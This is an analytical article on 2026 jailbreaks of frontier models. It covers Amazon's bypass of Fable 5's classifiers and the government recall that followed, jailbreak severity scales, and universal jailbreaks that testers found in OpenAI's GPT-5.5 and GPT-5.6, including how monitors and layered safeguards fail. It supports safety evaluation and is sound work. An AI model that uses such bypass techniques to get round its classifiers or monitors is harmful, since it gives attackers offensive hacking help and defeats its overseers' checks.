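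Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

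Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive required it to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

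The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work on standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

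### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so outsiders have had to infer the government's case from officials' remarks. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the fullest account, which David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave on 13 June. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also argued that because Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, a bypass that let people operate it could hardly be minor.

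An official gave Axios a related reason for singling out Anthropic. The official said other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration.

A jailbreak's seriousness depends on how much of the model's capability it gives an attacker, but both arguments judge it by the capability of the model behind the safeguards. Sacks would be right to call the jailbreak serious if it gave access to everything Mythos 5 can do. If it only got the model to repair code with known flaws, it gave an attacker much less, even though the underlying model was the same.

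Uncertainty is a better argument for the government. Officials had a report from a credible company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, about a model whose predecessor Anthropic had kept from the public. They couldn't know within a day whether the narrow jailbreak would lead to a wider one, and a pause is easy to reverse. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the recall would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This is a decent argument for taking a model offline for a few days while CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tries to reproduce and widen the jailbreak. It is a much weaker argument for a 90-minute deadline or for controls that lasted more than two weeks.

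The jailbreak may not have been the government's main concern. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. The company was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. The recall is therefore weak evidence of how serious the government's technical experts thought the jailbreak was.

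### Anthropic's reply and the outside experts

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal". Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied this standard to the whole industry.

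The description was incomplete. On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris described, since a script can test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw. Still, exploit code sounds worse than a list of known bugs, and Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had mentioned the code at the start.

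If any narrow jailbreak is enough to fail the government's standard, Anthropic is right that the standard would halt all releases. Resilient Cyber describes a recent proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks will be to find. But the official who spoke to Axios had described a narrower standard that applied only to models at Mythos's level, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could have stayed on the market. Anthropic therefore exaggerated the immediate effect, though its warning would become more accurate as other developers caught up, which Moussouris expected many of them to do within months.

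Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported about 100 signatures by 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 a day later. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". That seems right for the tasks in the Amazon report, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests of exploit building, in which Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the number of signatures adds little to the technical case. The signatories had a stronger point about defenders, who lost a useful tool while attackers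 could keep using other models.

Moussouris argued more specifically that defenders need models to fix code, explain the fix and test it, and that this behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Mowshowitz went further in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, arguing that the finding was not a jailbreak because the system had worked as intended. That is a little too generous to Anthropic, because the classifiers were supposed to block some of this behaviour, even if only as a precaution, and a rewording got past them.

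Other critics worried about the precedent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. This would hurt testing in particular, because a developer that can lose its main product over a minor finding has a reason to invite fewer testers.

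### When "other models can do it too" is a good defence

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reproduced the Amazon results with other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the one exploit demonstration produced it. They were five of Anthropic's own older or smaller models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

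There is a good argument that Amazon's demonstration did not justify a recall. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone who wanted that exploit could still get it from Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. A US order to American companies would not have removed Kimi K2.7 either. Withdrawing a model has drawbacks and no benefit if attackers can still get the same help as before.

But the comparison works only if the other models give this help to ordinary users. If GPT-5.5 produces the exploit for anyone who asks, blocking it on Fable 5 achieves nothing. If GPT-5.5 produces it only after a jailbreak, both companies have a weakness in their safeguards to fix, and neither weakness excuses the other. Anthropic said that other models needed no bypass to find the flaws, but it did not say whether they needed one to produce the exploit demonstration.

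The choice of targets is a bigger problem. A weaker model can match a stronger one on easy flaws and still do worse on hard ones. The Amazon researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that the demonstration was unremarkable, but the same request might have got more out of Fable 5 if the code had contained a subtle, unknown flaw. Trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos-class models can find would test this. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post describes no such test.

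The defence becomes much worse when every developer uses it. If three companies' models all help with the same dangerous task after the same simple jailbreak, each company can truthfully say that fixing its own model would change little, because the other two would still help. If all three accept that argument, none of them fixes its model, although fixing all three would remove the help.

It also allows the standard to drift. If each new model is 10% more capable than the best one available, each developer can call its contribution small, yet after eight releases the best public model is more than twice as capable as at the start. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. Sometimes a capability is less dangerous once it is common, because defenders have patched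 the vulnerabilities it can find, but sometimes the only change is that more attackers have it.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates a jailbreak as more serious if it affects more developers and models. Up to 4 points of its 0-to-10 score depend on this reach. A technique that worked on every company's model would therefore score higher than one that worked only on Fable 5. This is compatible with Anthropic's approach, because 0DIN's score helps to decide which technique the industry should fix first, while Anthropic's comparison helps to decide whether withdrawing one model would reduce the danger.

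A developer deciding about its own model can reasonably compare it with what attackers already have. A government can act on several developers at once, so it should also ask what attackers would have left if all those developers fixed the same vulnerability. In the case of the Amazon finding, attackers would probably still have about the same capabilities, because Kimi K2.7 is beyond the government's reach. If a jailbreak works only on the most capable American models, fixing it in all of them could leave attackers much less capable.

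### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic attributes the finding to Fable 5's wide safety margin, meaning that, as a precaution, its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. Someone can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which get the model to do something specific and dangerous. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

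A stricter model will have more jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has to get past a refusal. In Amazon's test, only Fable 5 refused the security review. Opus 4.8 does that task for anyone who asks, so getting it to do so isn't a jailbreak. A government that counts jailbreaks without considering what they unlock will punish the developers that block the most.

On the other hand, a developer can always claim afterwards that whatever got through was only in the margin. Anthropic published its four categories of cyber request only after the recall. The finding and fixing of flaws described in the Amazon report fall into the two mildest categories, but the categories would have been much better evidence if Anthropic had published them at launch.

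Anthropic fixed the problem anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles others.

Even with the fix, an attacker who repeated Amazon's test exactly would probably get much the same help as before, because blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that found the same flaws and produced the same exploit. The classifier is useful only if the technique would also have revealed flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find, and Anthropic's published comparison leaves that question open.

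Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish by how much. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this was the damage she had predicted. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, she wrote, so they are left with the weaker fallback model. She also thought that every US developer was now under pressure to block too much, to avoid being the next target of special controls. Reading about the subject can also trigger a false positive. The Resilient Cyber article reports that a classifier switched its writer to Opus 4.8 while he was using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks.

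CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the agency that had imposed the controls, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". If they thought the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the weakness of those safeguards called for a recall. But the judgement came without published numbers, at the end of a negotiation that both sides wanted to finish. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not say so.

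### Scoring a jailbreak

The recall might have gone differently if the two sides had had a common way to describe the finding. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points for four things:

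- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A score of zero ends the process, and the finding is CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
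- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in using AI it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full points, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, gets none.

The points add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

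The table shows scores on the scale for the Amazon finding and for a hypothetical jailbreak that lets Fable 5 carry out long hacking tasks as if it had no safeguards. The scores are illustrative and not Anthropic's own.

| | Amazon finding | Universal jailbreak, kept secret by a trusted tester | The same universal jailbreak, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since eight other models matched the exploit | Highest | Highest |
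| Breadth | Low, with several flaws but one kind of task | Highest | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium, with a simple request followed by manual work | High | High |
| Discoverability | High, since anyone might try it | None | Highest |
| Level | CJS-0 | Perhaps CJS-3 | CJS-4 |

The last column matches one of Anthropic's own examples. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

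The Amazon finding gets CJS-0 only because it scores zero in the first row, capability gain. It was easy to discover and not very hard to use, but those points don't count without a capability gain. If someone showed that the same request led Fable 5 to even one serious flaw that other models miss, the points in the other three rows would count too, and the level could rise by more than one step. The whole dispute between Anthropic and the government is therefore about one score, which depends on the targets that testers choose.

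Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. The same answer scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A lower score makes sense for a flaw that defenders can patch. But the score also falls when attackers have more powerful models available, so the scale has the same drift problem as the comparison it relies on.

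The rules for raising a severity level can also backfire. One of them raises the level when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and has no quick fix. Moussouris said much the same about the Amazon finding as a reason to leave the model alone, but under Anthropic's draft her argument could count towards a higher severity.

Four days before the controls ended, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a different scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). CNAS would judge a jailbreak by how universal it is, how dangerous the capabilities it unlocks are, how many people can obtain it, and its depth, meaning whether it works for single answers, longer conversations or long tasks the model does on its own. Depth is a useful addition because it would have captured the UK AI Security Institute's pre-launch finding of a jailbreak that worked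 on single questions but could not reliably get Fable 5 through a long task. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The response would increase with the risk, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

Having the government score jailbreaks would address a conflict of interest. Resilient Cyber compares Anthropic's plan to software companies rating their own security flaws, and favors having an independent standards group run the scale instead. It also draws on two decades of experience with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws. US agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to patch first, although the scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. The US government has since replaced that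 approach. Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is much less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems.

### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic used the new scale when it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. In the system card, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and still none for Fable 5. Its example of critical severity is a universal jailbreak that is easy to discover and weaponize, on a model that offers high uplift.

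That claim is weaker than it may seem, because the description excludes both a universal jailbreak that took a specialist team months to find and a narrow one that revealed a single disastrous flaw. Anthropic did not publish severity levels for the jailbreaks that testers found, so readers can't tell whether the worst was informational or just short of critical.

A successful jailbreak of the new model is also more useful to attackers. Without safeguards, the model built working exploits in 98% of trials on Anthropic's Firefox test, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. In tests with Anthropic's automated attacker, its safeguards were about as robust as Fable 5's. If both results are right, the remaining risk went up slightly, because a jailbreak is about as hard to achieve and gives attackers a more capable model.

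Anthropic also changed what it blocks. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for anyone who asks, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine because they usually lack the source. With this change, Anthropic concedes much of Moussouris's argument. In one outside test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy now permits both, although they are close to what led to the recall in June. The attacker did not get a working exploit, and it got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use.

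The testing company 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted behaviour and that the other ten combined answers that its policy allows individually. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, and each time a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

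Results like these are hard to place on the severity scale because no single answer broke the rules and Fable 5.1 did only part of the work. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the capability gain is close to zero and the finding is minor. In June, Anthropic tested eight other models before relying on that argument, but in September it reported only an expectation.

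## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: release after government testers had broken the safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to the public even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in both. A technical problem kept the institute from checking OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.5, which came out in April. The institute did test several rounds of fixes to GPT-5.6, which came out in July, and bypassed every round it tested. OpenAI argued that a single failure is not enough for an attacker to do severe harm, because the attacker has to get past many barriers. That argument is good for most jailbreaks but much weaker for universal ones that work on long hacking tasks, some of which the institute also found.

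### GPT-5.5: a fix the institute could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The two models performed similarly in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with GPT-5.5 succeeding in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

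The simulated network had no active defenders, and GPT-5.5 did worse against well-protected software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes letting the model search for flaws in widely used programs, including web browsers, for days at a time. The model found some promising flaws but never built a complete working attack, so OpenAI rated it "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". But Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, found that it would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker, so the safeguards were still very important.

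The main safeguard is a cybersecurity version of the classifier and monitor that OpenAI used for biology in 2025. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also began blocking all but vetted users from running large-scale automated searches for flaws and from chaining exploits.

The institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It got forbidden answers to every malicious request that OpenAI had given them, including in multi-step tasks where the model used software tools. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model even though the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

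The institute published its own account about a week after the launch. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises it and matches the system card on the jailbreak, the changes and the failed check. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also gives the six-hour figure. None of the three explains what the configuration problem was, or why OpenAI didn't supply a corrected version before launch.

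OpenAI also reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. But it describes those campaigns separately from the institute's jailbreak, and it does not say whether anyone tried that jailbreak on the final version.

### What a blocked attack proves

After a fix, testers can replay the attack that worked to check whether the fix stops it. To find out whether the safeguards are now hard to break by any route, they have to search again for new attacks.

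A replay is quick, and it is worth doing because a fix may not work or may never reach the version that people use. But it covers only the attack that testers already know about. A developer can claim more or less at launch depending on what testers did after the fix:

| After the fix | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the final version | It changed the safeguards in response to a known attack |
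| Testers replayed the attack and it failed | That attack no longer works in the form they tried |
| Testers tried variations and those failed too | The fix covers more than one version of the attack |
| Experts searched afresh for a set time and found nothing | People with the same skill and access probably need longer than that |

OpenAI published evidence that it changed its safeguards after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but not that the changes stopped that jailbreak. It did publish evidence that the specific jailbreaks its other testers had found no longer worked. The company did not report that anyone had searched the final version again for jailbreaks. Its bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology was to run after the launch and did not cover hacking.

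Mowshowitz argued in *GPT 5.5* that if the institute could break the safeguards in six hours, someone equally skilled could probably break the fixed version in "modestly more than six hours". He thought OpenAI had patched the easiest holes and that many others remained.

How much a patch helps depends on how many other jailbreaks exist. Suppose there are *N* universal jailbreaks, testers are equally likely to come across each of them, and the first one takes six hours on average. Fixing one of them raises the average time for the next to

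6 × *N* / (*N* − 1) hours.

With 20 jailbreaks, the time rises from 6 hours to about 6.3, and with only two, it doubles to 12. A good fix may also close many related vulnerabilities at once, in which case Mowshowitz's guess is too pessimistic. A replay gives the same result in all of these cases, so it can't show which one applies.

Three working days of new testing on a correctly configured version would have given OpenAI decent evidence about whether its changes had made a real difference. If experts still needed six hours on average to break the safeguards after the fix, they would fail in 24 hours of work only about 2% of the time. It is hard to see why a launch could not wait three working days, especially for a model about as good at hacking as the one Anthropic was holding back.

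A lack of visible harm in the first week or so after a launch is very weak evidence of how much risk the developer took. GPT-5.5's public release therefore doesn't show that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution with Mythos Preview, although The Decoder suggests it does.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Sol was the most capable of its three sizes, and Terra and Luna were cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the announcement. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that only those the White House had specifically approved got access, which would give the government a larger role than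 OpenAI describes.

OpenAI agreed to this reluctantly. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release, and said that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. It also gave its own reason for a staged release, that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

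A preview like this is a good test of false positives, because the partners use the model for real work and complain when the safeguards get in the way. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Trusted partners have little reason to attack the model, so the preview is a poor test of robustness. The main security benefit was that red-teamers got 13 more days before the public had access.

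OpenAI may have used some of that time to make the safeguards stricter. At the general release on 9 July, it wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, a claim that was not among the key points of the June card. Some of the extra blocks will be false positives, so the figure does not measure how much protection increased. OpenAI acknowledged the false positives and let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

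### Broken in every round

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the general release, includes the institute's findings. The institute tested the system in rounds, and OpenAI changed it in response to the jailbreaks the institute reported. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks on its own, such as finding flaws and building exploits, and seemed not to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

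As in 2025, the testers could read OpenAI's policies and the monitor's private reasoning, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this access and would probably need longer to break the safeguards, though nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

This access makes the results only somewhat less alarming, because someone who gets hold of a jailbreak may not need the access that a tester needed to find it. The institute's automated attack of 2025 also beat Anthropic's classifiers using only information about whether they had blocked each attempt. Giving testers more information than attackers have is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing it.

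By launch day, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations had similar access from 3 June. OpenAI makes a firmer claim about their findings, saying it mitigated all of them before launch, but it does not publish how many there were or how long they took to find.

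The public knows more about the fixes to GPT-5.6 than about those to GPT-5.5, because in each new round the institute tested a system that OpenAI had just repaired. The repairs may well have stopped the attacks that prompted them, but they never stopped the institute from finding another universal jailbreak. At launch, the institute had not yet tried and failed to find a new jailbreak with the final repairs in place, so OpenAI could not claim that finding one would take an expert more than a few hours.

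OpenAI published this result plainly, which many companies would not have done, but did not give it much prominence. The card opens with the six most important things to know about GPT-5.6. The list leaves out the institute's success in every round, but includes that OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks "so that gaps are addressed". Someone who read only that list would get too favourable an impression of the safeguards.

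### The argument from layered barriers

The main reason for releasing the model was that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and OpenAI had put barriers along the whole chain. The barriers are the usual safeguards, from refusals to account reviews, and new classifiers that monitor Sol's internal activations and can pause an answer until a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

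The argument works well when the barriers fail independently. In biology, Sol itself responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe test prompts, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. In a separate test, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% of the risky biology examples. If those rates held for the same requests and the failures were unrelated, about 0.3% of requests would get past both. OpenAI sensibly trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make them less likely to fail on the same requests.

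In cybersecurity, the monitors caught 80.6% of the risky examples, compared with 81.6% at the preview. These examples were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be higher. Missing one in five need not be disastrous if an attack takes many steps. If the monitors had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each step, an attacker would complete five steps undetected about once in 3,600 tries.

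A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation. If it gets past the monitors on the first step, it will probably get past them on the fifth, so five steps may be hardly more difficult than one. OpenAI acknowledges this difference. It worries less about task-specific jailbreaks because useful hacking help takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and the effort required would rise rapidly for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each. By the same reasoning, a universal jailbreak that works throughout a long task is the worst result that testing could produce, and the institute repeatedly found jailbreaks of this kind.

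A jailbreak cannot give a model new abilities, and OpenAI found that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The company's most serious scenarios were a break-in at an industrial control system, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks. It thought that the groups who might try these still lacked the necessary skills, money and equipment, and that Sol's help would not necessarily change that. For these scenarios, Sol's own limits are better evidence of safety than the monitors are.

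But OpenAI also wanted to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. Sol's limits are much less reassuring here, and this is the biggest gap in OpenAI's case. In the institute's tests, Sol completed the 32-step network attack in seven of ten attempts, up from two for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it was inside and someone had told it to attack. A criminal with a working universal jailbreak might get most of that ability.

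### OpenAI's other reasons, and the objections to them

OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. When blocking was off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's capability. When the safeguards were on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's fixes.

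The drop from 10% to zero is a real improvement, but it was measured by replaying a known attack. OpenAI wrote in June that a protection is not robust enough if it works only against a fixed set of known attacks. The amount of computing time is a poor guide to robustness, as were the thousands of hours spent red-teaming GPT-5, because both measure how hard OpenAI looked for weaknesses. The institute's results are better evidence of the weaknesses that remained.

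Account enforcement may be a stronger defence because, as OpenAI said of ChatGPT Agent, developing a jailbreak from scratch sets off many warnings, and OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account. But OpenAI published no figure for how quickly it would have caught the institute's testers, and a finished jailbreak that fools the monitors may set off few warnings when someone else uses it.

Enforcement is harder when attackers use another company's product built on GPT-5.6. The safeguards still apply to these products, so Heath Callahan overstated the danger when he objected in Forkast that every agent built on the model inherits its ability to find flaws. But OpenAI makes it optional for businesses to label their traffic by user. If a business does not, OpenAI may have to choose between restricting all of that business's customers and taking no action against the attacker.

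OpenAI also reserved the most sensitive abilities for people and organisations it had vetted. This lets vetted defenders use those abilities, but the restriction keeps attackers out only while the safeguards on the public version hold. Chained exploit development was one of the reserved abilities, and some of the institute's jailbreaks worked on exploit building, so a criminal who found such a jailbreak could get help building exploits without applying for access.

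Finally, OpenAI promised to keep testing after launch, with continuous automated attacks, a team to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, and more work with the institute. This was necessary because the institute expected to find more jailbreaks, but it does not address jailbreaks that people find and keep secret.

The best argument for releasing the model quickly was that defenders needed it. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, though the company warned that this advantage might not last. Mowshowitz accepted this argument and the one from layered barriers. He guessed that the defences were robust enough for now, and thought a fast release would probably make the world safer if the classifiers could tell attack from defence. He wrote this during the preview, before the institute's findings were public, and those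 findings cast doubt on whether the classifiers could do so. On balance the release was defensible, but more because Sol's capabilities were still limited than because its safeguards had held.

The US government's treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cannot have depended mainly on how badly testers had broken each model's safeguards. A government order took Fable 5 offline over a narrow jailbreak, although it had no known universal one. Four weeks later, GPT-5.6 was released to the public after a preview that the government had requested, even though every round of testing had found universal jailbreaks. Some of the difference may be justified. Mowshowitz guessed that Sol's hacking ability was only about a third of the way from GPT-5.5's to that of Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without hacking safeguards. However, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench,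 a test of building exploits. OpenAI had also consulted the government before launching, while Anthropic's relations with it were already poor.

In August, OpenAI gave new versions of Sol and Luna to more ChatGPT users, replacing one of the GPT-5.5 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that the new versions have the same safeguards as in July. The institute's list of posts up to late October includes none about GPT-5.6's safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether later rounds of testing ended differently.

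## GPT-6 Astra: a higher risk rating and checks before internal use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with its highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical". The best argument for releasing GPT-5.6, that even a jailbroken copy could do only limited damage, no longer applied. Astra's safeguards are probably much stronger than GPT-5.6's, but OpenAI published no jailbreak results from the UK AI Security Institute, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing. The "Critical" rating also required safeguards during development, before anyone outside the company could use the model.

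### What "Critical" means

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them.
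- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra qualified. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most persuasive evidence, two tests in which the company's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. In one test, it took 29 hours to find new flaws in a widely used browser and build an attack that took over the computer running it. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. In the other test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

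Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence because the test uses publicly known vulnerabilities, some of which the model had memorized. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and instead used a different one it had memorized.

The rating involved some judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was still right to choose the higher rating, because a rating that was too high would mean some delay and extra false positives, whereas one that was too low could have left a very capable hacking tool with inadequate safeguards.

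Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model rated "High", the level below "Critical", until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. The safeguards must cover both people misusing the model and the model causing harm that nobody asked for.

### How well Astra resists jailbreaks

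OpenAI first tested the model without classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
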